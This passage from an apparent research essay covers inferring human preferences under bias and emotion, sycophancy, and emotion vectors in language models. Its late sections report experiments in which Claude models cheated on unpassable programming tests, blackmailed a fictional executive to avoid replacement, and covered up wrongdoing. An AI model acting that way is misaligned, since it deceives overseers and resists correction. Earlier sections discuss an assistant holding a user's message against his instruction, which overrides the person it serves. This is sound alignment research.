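Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. Anyone who could read her reasoning would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. With a real brain, though, an observer would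 first have to know which activity represents the cards. The insula's activity in the ultimatum game shows how uncertain such readings can be.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Some assumption is unavoidable, so it matters how much harm a wrong one does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the answer. They gave an otherwise rational decision-maker one of eight biases, including random slips, short-sightedness, an illusion of control over chance events, and loss aversion. A program then tried to infer each simulated person's preferences from their actions.

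When the program knew a person's bias, it often learned more about what they wanted than it did from a perfectly rational person. This happened at one strength or more for every bias except the one based on prospect theory. In a driving simulation, for example, the driver had one of four goals, which gave different weights to things like speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever goal he had. One who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless he cared a lot about speed, in which case he left the road to overtake.

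| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Log loss is the average of −log(probability given to the true goal), so lower is better. The last column converts it back into a probability. For the most far-sighted driver, that probability is 25%, the same as guessing among four goals, so the program learned almost nothing from that driver.

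But when the program wrongly treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had never watched them. For example, a short-sighted walker may take a small reward nearby because he hasn't noticed a large one further away, and the program will infer that the large one isn't worth much more to him. The program often did much better if it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength.

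One of the eight biases, pessimism, is fairly close to an emotion, as fearful people tend to be pessimistic too. To simulate it, Chan and colleagues multiplied the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value), with a negative ω, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. With an ω of −1, an even chance of an outcome worth 1 or −1 becomes an 88% chance of the bad one. But a simulated person's pessimism stayed equally strong throughout, whatever happened to him, so it models a fixed outlook rather than a changing emotion.

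In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a model can predict a person's behavior almost exactly and still lead to badly wrong conclusions about what she wants. To construct this worst case, they had to make the person behave oddly at precisely the actions that the system happened to observe, which is unlikely in practice.

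They also proved a more encouraging result. Under a condition called log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most

(2 / c) × (average mismatch between real and assumed behaviour),

where c is a positive number that depends on how sharply the person's choices respond to the reward. If c is 0.5, halving the mismatch from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the limit on the error from 0.4 to 0.2. Roughly, log-concavity means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better never makes her switch to vanilla. Strong emotion might break this condition, for instance in a player who performs well for a small prize and freezes when the prize is large.

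Hong and colleagues then tested the idea in simulations and on ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the players' actual behaviour, its estimate of their goal improved, and they saw no sign that a small mismatch caused a very large error in that estimate. The test was fairly easy, though, because the goal was a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad, and the researchers used one model for all ten players.

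These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assumed that the correct model of a person would identify a single true reward. The results also don't show that the usual model is safe. The limit grows with the mismatch, so it is not very reassuring when the mismatch is large, as it was when Chan and colleagues' program modeled short-sighted people as Boltzmann-rational.

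### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. A recommendation system has data on what she watches but not on how much she enjoys it. If it assumes she already knows her tastes, it will wrongly treat her early experiments as preferences.

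Suppose the system assumes only that she gets better at choosing, so that the enjoyment she loses per film falls towards zero. It can do nearly as well as she does by recommending whatever kind of film she watched last. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1 and she loses 20 units over 1,000 films by experimenting, a system that copies her loses at most 21. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this assumption is not enough to recover her full preferences. Once she watches nothing but thrillers, the system can't determine whether she likes comedies almost as much or hates them.

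The system can learn more if she keeps making slips. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, has learned her own tastes, and chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. Then a thriller must be worth 0.69 more to her than a comedy and 1.79 more than a documentary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that estimates based on such frequencies become accurate over time if the system knows β. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that imperfect choices can reveal more than perfect ones.

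In both versions, the learner's errors come from ignorance and shrink as she gains experience, but emotional errors may persist. Someone who is terrified of flying may drive for thirty years and never learn that she would have been happier on the plane. A system built to assume that choices improve with experience would infer that she prefers to drive.

### Discounting suspect judgments

Instead of using one β for everybody, a developer can lower it for judgments that look unreliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model estimate the probability, D, that a rater's choice reflected a cognitive bias. They then set β for that choice to

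β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β reaches one half and k controls how sharply it falls.

For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets a β of 0.05. When the reward model still scores two responses equally, each comparison influences the scores in proportion to its β. Three biased raters then have a combined influence of about 0.15, compared with 0.95 for a single unbiased rater, so the minority view prevails.

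Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Before training on these preferences, a language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β lowered this to about 1.8%, while training with a separate β for each judgment raised it to 67.6%.

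The improvement depends on how well the judge detects bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for four kinds that it identified less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where its verdicts were consistently the reverse of the correct ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore still applies to the method, because someone had to say which answers were mistakes.

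That was easy here because the questions had correct answers. For the people who choose A when calm and B when upset, lowering β for the upset judgments would make the inferred preference follow the calm ones, but it would not show that the calm ones should count for more. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer. They did not measure or simulate feelings. Their smaller dataset covers errors such as the gambler's fallacy and overconfidence, which a rater might make in any mood.

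### Language models as interpreters of people

When a language model judges whether a choice was biased, its assumptions about people affect the result. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. GPT-4o's answers were closer to people's real choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose instead.

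Researchers also tested the models on the reverse task, inferring what someone wants from what they chose. The models compared 47 choices and judged how strongly each showed that a person liked a particular sweet. For example, taking it instead of two other sweets is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings, or 0.87 when the items were electric shocks.

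GPT-4o's inferences about what a choice reveals thus closely match people's, even though it predicts choices badly. They probably match because people also assume that others choose rationally. This makes human approval a poor check on a model's interpretations. If someone takes the train because she panicked about flying, both a language model and a human reviewer may infer that she likes trains.

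Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. More recent studies mostly look at how language models themselves choose, which may differ from what they assume about people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a simple version of prospect theory almost perfectly predicted the choices of models trained to reason, but was much less accurate for leading conversational models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports loss-aversion estimates between 0.88 and 1.59, where 1 means no loss aversion. Estimates for people average about 2. So a developer can't assume a language model will share, or even detect, the biases of the person whose choices it is interpreting.

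### Training with the prospect-theory value curve

Developers can also build a theory of human bias into training. Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that popular training methods work partly because they treat gains and losses somewhat as people do. Their own method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses a modified version of prospect theory's value curve. It needs only a label saying whether each response is good or bad, so people don't have to compare pairs of responses.

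In KTO, a "gain" is an increase in how likely the language model is to write a response. Let r be the logarithm of the response's probability now divided by its probability before this training, and let z be a reference point based on how far the model has drifted overall. The value of a response is

λ_D / (1 + exp(−β × (r − z))) if it is good, and λ_U / (1 + exp(−β × (z − r))) if it is bad.

Training tries to make these values as large as possible, which makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely.

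With the default settings, β is 0.1 and both λs are 1. A good response then has a value of 0.50 at the reference point, 0.73 when r is 10 above it and 0.88 when r is 20 above it. The second increase of 10 adds less than the first, as in prospect theory. But when r is 10 below the reference point, the value is 0.27, so a loss lowers the value exactly as much as an equal gain raises it. KTO therefore has no loss aversion by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues also left out prospect theory's probability weights, because raters don't see the odds of a model's possible responses.

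The researchers compared KTO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains directly on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The table shows the percentage of questions that one language model answered correctly after each kind of training.

| Training | School mathematics | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default settings | 53.5 | 52.6 |
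| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad responses counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with good responses counting double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The reference point and the curve both improved the results, but making bad responses count double, which is close to the usual estimate of human loss aversion, made them worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a heavier weight on bad responses might still suit tasks such as preventing abusive language, where avoiding harm matters more than producing excellent answers.

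KTO's success is therefore weak evidence that training should imitate human psychology. Its curve also has a mechanical advantage, because it flattens at both ends, so responses that the model already strongly favours or disfavours have little effect on training. This limits the effect of wrong ratings, but the model may also fail to learn from difficult examples that were rated correctly.

Later researchers have moved the approach further from human judgment. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts it to systems that control continuous movement, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) reworks it for comparisons between pairs of responses. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies it to computer code, using feedback from running the program. That feedback doesn't depend on a person's reaction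 to failure, so the curve can be useful there without describing how people feel about losing.

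## Which human preferences an AI system should act on

An AI system that could correctly predict what someone would choose when angry and when calm would still have to decide which choice to act on. For example, a man whose manager has just taken credit for a year of his work might write a furious resignation letter at midnight and tell his AI assistant to email it to the whole department. The assistant, which has handled his correspondence for years, might correctly predict that by morning he will want to keep the job.

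### Choice, reflection and experience

The man's revealed preference, the one he acts on, is to send the letter. His reflective preference is the one he would stand by after thinking calmly and with the relevant information. He dislikes the job, but he is paying for his sister's degree, and on reflection he puts that first. If someone asked him what he wanted, his answer would be a stated preference, which might match either of the other two or neither.

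A system could instead serve his experienced well-being, meaning how good or bad his life feels as he lives it. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished this from the utility that economists infer from choices. They proposed measuring it moment by moment and adding up the results:

total utility = sum of (how good each moment feels × how long it lasts).

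Suppose the man's days in his present job rate 1 on average, on a scale from −10 to 10, so a year there totals 365. If he resigns, he will spend 90 days looking for work at −2 and the other 275 in a better job at 3, for a total of −180 + 825 = 645. Over a year he would feel better for leaving, although on reflection he wants to stay. But he would feel worse for the first three months, and his running total would not match the total for staying until day 225, so the answer depends on how long a period the system counts.

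The system can't find this total by asking him afterwards, because people remember experiences selectively. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 students held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water became slightly less cold. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, but 69% chose to repeat the longer one. They seem to have remembered the end of each trial better than its length.

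### Ranking by engagement

Social media ranking algorithms act on users' revealed preferences. They predict which posts a user will reply to, share or linger over, and show those posts first.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter's algorithm with 806 American users. For each user, a browser extension collected the ten posts the algorithm would have shown first, and the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users rated all of these in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. They judged how angry the author was, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

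The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent posts, as a fraction of the usual spread between users.

| Users' ratings | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political posts were much angrier, and users wanted them less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm. The audit doesn't show which feed was better for experienced well-being, because the algorithm's posts made readers slightly happier but also sadder and more anxious.

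Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out posts from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Following people's stated preferences may therefore make a feed more comfortable without making it fairer. The third feed is also only a rough guide to reflective preferences, because users answered quickly and the researchers chose from only about twenty posts per user.

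More recent studies have compared feeds with people's values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) who completed a survey of their values. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values than posts that matched them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose which values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the order based on engagement.

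### Two selves and one session

Even a company that wants only to make its users happy can make this mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, using a model of a user with an impulsive self and a considered self.

The considered self gets a value of v on average from each post until it has had enough. After each post, it wants to continue with probability q. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive self doesn't weigh any of this. With probability p, a post is so tempting that the user moves straight on to the next one, even if the considered self wants to leave. If the user visits at all, the averages are

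posts viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p), and

benefit to the considered self = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p).

When v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, the considered self wants five posts on average. The table shows what happens as the company makes posts more tempting, and then if it makes them more interesting instead.

| Change | p | q | Posts viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
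| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Most tempting that users will accept | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A visit of ten posts may be worth 10 or nothing to the user, and the company can't tell which from the length of the visit. If the company makes the posts any more tempting, the user's considered self will expect to lose by visiting, and the user will suddenly quit. But if more tempting posts are also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point.

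Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without argument, that the considered self's preferences are the person's actual preferences. Much of the dispute about the midnight letter is over whether this assumption is right.

### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot developers can make a similar mistake with users' approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the behaviour included "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

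The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it did well on the standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to those users than to the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

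Users' ratings may only partly explain sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces it mainly to earlier stages of training, when a model learns from ordinary text and example answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preference data and found that people only somewhat favoured answers that validated the user, and often where agreement was appropriate.

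### Whether people like flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 models' answers to requests for advice with answers from people. People endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 47 percentage points more often. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* in 2026 included three experiments with 2,405 people.

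In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. In another experiment, 1,364 people either talked to one of these assistants every other day for three weeks or used none. Those with the sycophantic assistant felt better after each conversation than those with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. The difference is small, but it suggests that people can choose an assistant and enjoy talking to it, yet be slightly worse off in their dealings with other people.

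Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found more reassuring results. They had 1,500 people make economic decisions of 30 kinds, such as how to invest or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they hadn't. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The chatbot's facts and counterarguments seem to have helped despite the slant. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable.

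These findings are compatible if people like more agreement than a neutral assistant gives, but not much more than current models provide. The subject probably matters too, since few people feel as strongly about a portfolio as about a quarrel. The man at midnight is more like the people in Cheng and colleagues' study, who were discussing their own conflicts.

### The case for correcting

Behavioural welfare economics studies what is good for people who make mistakes, and it offers ways to disregard a bad choice. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that X is better for a person than Y only if he never chooses Y when he could have X. Neither sending the letter nor keeping the job is better for the man by this test, because he chooses one at midnight and the other in the morning. The test can rank the two only if the economist discards one of his choices, which Bernheim and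 Rangel allow when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood his options. If the manager had in fact credited him in a message that he hadn't read, the midnight choice would be the obvious one to discard. Anger alone is a weaker reason to discard it.

Other economists correct the choice itself. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed using prospect theory to remove biases from patients' answers. Suppose an operation would either cure a patient or kill him, and he would accept it only if the chance of a cure were at least 90%. If a cure has a utility of 1 and death 0, his present condition seems to have a utility of 0.90. But under prospect theory's 1992 estimates, people treat a 90% chance of a gain as if it were about 71%. The utility of his condition is then only about 0.71, leaving aside loss aversion, which the method also corrects. A doctor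 who relied on the corrected figure would recommend an operation with an 80% chance of success, although the patient would refuse it.

People also have preferences about which of their desires they act on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that an addict can want a drug and also want not to act on that desire. Similarly, a man who asks an AI assistant to send an angry resignation letter may not want to be someone who resigns in a rage. If so, an assistant that delayed sending the letter would be serving another of his own wishes rather than an economist's idea of rationality.

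In 2003 Colin Camerer and colleagues defended "asymmetric paternalism", which means policies that greatly help people who are making a mistake and do very little harm to everyone else. One of their examples was a cooling-off period, during which a buyer can cancel a purchase. If holding a letter overnight does 1 unit of harm to a sender who would be glad to have sent it, and prevents 50 units of harm to one who would regret it, the delay is worthwhile on average when more than one sender in 51 would regret sending the letter.

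### The case against

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that behavioural welfare economists treat a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to work out what the inner agent wants by correcting for the shell's faults. They reject this approach because, they argue, psychology provides no evidence of such an agent.

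They imagine a "SuperReasoner" with perfect information, attention and self-control. In a cafeteria, he may still feel more like cake when the cake is at the front and more like fruit when the fruit is. This isn't a reasoning mistake, because reasoning doesn't determine how much he should want cake. Removing all of a person's errors would therefore not reveal one true preference between cake and fruit.

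The man's calm state is no more neutral than his angry one. In the morning he may want to stay because he has thought about his sister, or because he is afraid of his manager. If he would answer differently at breakfast, at his desk and on holiday, someone has to decide which answer counts. An economist who picks the breakfast answer is making a value judgment, and so is a system that assumes a frightened passenger still wants to fly.

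This criticism is strongest against methods that claim to recover a hidden preference, such as the corrected utility for the patient's condition. It is weaker against Frankfurt's argument. If the man asked his assistant last month to hold anything he wrote in anger, the assistant can respect that request without assuming that he has an inner rational agent.

Paternalism is a problem even if calm preferences are better. Suppose senders would regret 50 of every 1,000 late-night messages, and a system delays 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It will delay 40 messages correctly and 95 wrongly, so about 70% of its delays will be mistakes. With the losses given above, the delays would still do much more good than harm overall. But a man whose job offer expired at midnight would lose far more than 1 unit, and people may reasonably object to a machine judging their state of mind, whether or not the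 delays do more good than harm. They would have more reason to object if their employer ran the assistant.

People may also recognize something while emotional that they later talk themselves out of. In *Love and Knowledge* (1989), the philosopher Alison Jaggar argued that "outlaw" emotions, such as a worker's resentment of treatment that everyone else accepts, can alert people to an injustice before they can explain it. Jonathan Bennett had earlier discussed a scene in which Huckleberry Finn reaches the monstrous conclusion that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but his sympathy for Jim rightly stops him.

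A defender of reflective preferences can reply that Huck's judgment was badly informed, and that he would have sided with his sympathy if he had reflected better. Even if so, he would have needed to consider his feelings when reflecting, and a system that filtered them out would have made his reflection worse. The man's anger is also integral to his decision rather than incidental, so he may learn something about the job from it.

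Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They reject approaches that start from preferences and ask which one to satisfy, partly because preferences don't capture what people value or why. A good human assistant might ask "Are you sure?" without first estimating the man's utility function. But roles can be ambiguous. A secretary would probably send the letter, while a friend might argue with him.

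### When the system changes the preference

All these positions are harder to apply if the assistant affects what the man wants. If it tells him his anger is justified, he may be more determined in the morning, and the prediction that he will change his mind may no longer hold.

Feeds can have this effect. In a 2023 experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, so turning off the algorithm did not undo its influence (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026).

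Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, therefore treat a person's preferences as something that changes during the interaction, alongside their beliefs and circumstances. A system should try to improve the person's experienced well-being, but only in ways that meet certain constraints. One is reflective endorsement:

dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the person's final preferences ≤ a set limit.

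Another limits the conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Sending the letter might satisfy the man's desire for revenge but conflict with his commitment to his sister.

Reflective endorsement is not enough on its own, because an assistant that flattered the man for a year could make him glad he resigned, regardless of how resigning had affected him. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation, but someone still has to decide how much influence is too much.

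Their paper also describes a stricter test by Micah Carroll and colleagues. It allows a system to act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing, according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes, so the test could leave an assistant with little else it was allowed to do. And for the man, doing nothing is not neutral, because the assistant would be refusing his request.

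### What to do at midnight

None of these writers discusses this letter, but each view suggests what a designer should have the assistant do.

| View | What the assistant does | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Sends the letter | A new instruction from him |
| Reflective preference | Keeps the letter as a draft until morning | Evidence that he calmly decided to resign weeks ago |
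| Experienced well-being | Drafts a polite resignation, and encourages him to leave even if he wants to stay | Poor prospects of finding a better job |
| Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden | Points out any factual error, then sends the letter | His accepting an offer to wait |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Asks him to confirm, as a good assistant would, then sends the letter | A different agreed standard for assistants |
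| Kanwal and Tran | Avoids inflaming him or steering him, and helps him weigh the letter against his other commitments | Evidence that he would later endorse having sent it |

The views conflict less over a short pause than over a refusal. If the assistant holds the letter, the man can still send it at eight, but he can't take it back once the whole department has read it. Asking "Send now, or at eight?" takes him a few seconds and leaves the choice with him. Every view except a strict reading of revealed preference gives a designer some reason to ask.

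If he answers "now", the designer has to decide whether the assistant should act on that answer. One option is to let users choose in advance, while calm, whether the assistant may hold messages they write in anger. The assistant then doesn't have to guess what he would want if he were calmer, but his earlier decision overrides his current one, even though he may have learned something since. The designer could therefore let him lift the hold at midnight by retyping the manager's name and the words "I resign", which would take enough effort to stop an impulse but still let him resign if he had made up his mind.

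## Whether language models choose as if they had emotions

If angry text or repeated failure at a task changed a language model's choices much as emotions change a person's, designers would be wrong to assume, as they usually do, that an AI assistant stays calm when it handles a furious letter.

People often run together three different claims about this:

- Language models write emotional language.
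- Emotion-like states inside a model change what it does.
- The model feels something.

Chatbots often apologise and express enthusiasm, so nobody disputes that language models use emotional language. But an apology could be a stock phrase with no connection to the model's other behaviour. An internal state could also change a model's choices without the model feeling anything, as the shifting goal weights did in the simulated survival agent. The experiments so far mostly test whether emotion-like states change choices, and they can't show whether a model feels anything.

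### Finding emotion vectors

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for the pattern of activations, or vector, that goes with each of 171 emotion words. For "desperate", they proceeded as follows:

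1. Claude wrote short stories in which a character felt desperate, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics.
2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results over all the desperate stories and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions.
4. They removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

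Suppose each list had only two numbers. If the desperate stories averaged (5, 2) and all the stories averaged (3, 2), the vector would be (2, 0), and a high first number would be a sign of desperation.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changed between versions of the message. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply and the "calm" vector became less active.

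The vectors are also arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. The main dimension along which they vary correlates with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81), and the second correlates with ratings of how intense it is (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this surprising, and other models give similar results. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 for pleasantness in a Google model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. Part of the pattern was already present in the numbers the model assigns to single words before it processes them in context. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reported peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models, though the results for intensity depended on which model had written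 the stories.

Such a map probably comes from human writing, and a model could have one that doesn't affect its choices. Neither replication tested whether the vectors affect behaviour. To find out, researchers have to "steer" the model by adding a vector to its activations while it runs.

### Steering preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked Claude which of two it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs. They turned the answers into Elo scores, the system that chess federations use to rate players:

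P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Elo of A − Elo of B) / 400)).

The Elo model is the usual logistic model of choice, with Elo scores as the utilities and a β of about 0.0058. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

Claude tended to prefer activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and to reject those that activated "hostile" (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model by adding one vector at a time while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities were otherwise evenly matched, Claude would choose the steered one 77% of the time after a gain of 212 points and 15% of the time after a loss of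 303.

Across the 35 vectors the researchers tried, the effect of steering closely followed each vector's original correlation with preference (the correlation between the two was 0.85). Disruption of the model alone would not explain the direction of these changes, so this is good evidence that the vectors influence what Claude says it prefers.

The result is weaker evidence of anything like a mood, because the researchers added the vector to the description of an option. A person could prefer "blissful" data formatting to ordinary data formatting without being in a good mood. The result resembles the affect heuristic, in which a good feeling about something, such as nuclear power, makes it seem both safe and useful.

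### Desperation and calm

In other experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model throughout a task. In some tasks, the model could cheat on programming tests that no honest solution could pass. In others, it could blackmail an executive at a fictional company who was about to restrict or replace it. Steering toward the "desperate" vector increased cheating and blackmail, and steering toward "calm" reduced both. The blackmail tests used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, which blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials without steering. The released version rarely does so.

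Activation of the "desperate" vector also rose without steering as the model's attempts at a programming task failed, and fell once a cheat had passed the tests. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model wrote outbursts in capital letters, but when they increased "desperate", it sometimes cheated after reasoning that read as composed and methodical. Steering moderately toward anger increased blackmail, while steering strongly toward it led the model to reveal the executive's secret to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

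The researchers call these states "functional emotions". In their summary for general readers, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), they warn that none of this shows whether language models feel anything.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that the vectors represent emotions even in this limited sense. Stories about desperate people are mostly about people running out of options, so the "desperate" vector may simply represent running out of options. Peiris also draws on Anthropic's further experiments with emotion vectors, reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Vectors for unpleasant emotions made that model stop and think, so it took fewer destructive actions. But a vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same effect as one for paranoia. Perhaps both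 vectors represented situations that call for care.

Some of Peiris's other arguments are less convincing. Peiris finds it odd that unpleasant emotions prevent one kind of misbehaviour while desperation precedes another, but Lerner and Keltner's theory predicts that two unpleasant emotions can have opposite effects. Peiris also finds it odd that the "satisfied" vector rose as the model presented a wrong proof, but mathematicians are often pleased with wrong proofs. And in Lerner and Keltner's theory, human emotions involve a judgment about the situation, such as how much control one has, so the two interpretations may be closer than Peiris suggests.

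The dispute matters for monitoring models. Anthropic studied episodes in which Mythos Preview covered up its own wrongdoing, but reported no emotion-vector results for them. Peiris proposes checking whether the vectors change during those episodes. If the vectors don't change, a monitor that tracked desperation would miss the cover-ups.

The link between pleasant emotions and preference may also be weaker in newer models. According to Peiris, the system card reports that the models' preference for a task correlated with the intensity of the emotion vectors it activated (0.35 to 0.43), but not consistently with their pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). Anthropic took this as a sign of engagement rather than pleasure.

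### Steering smaller models

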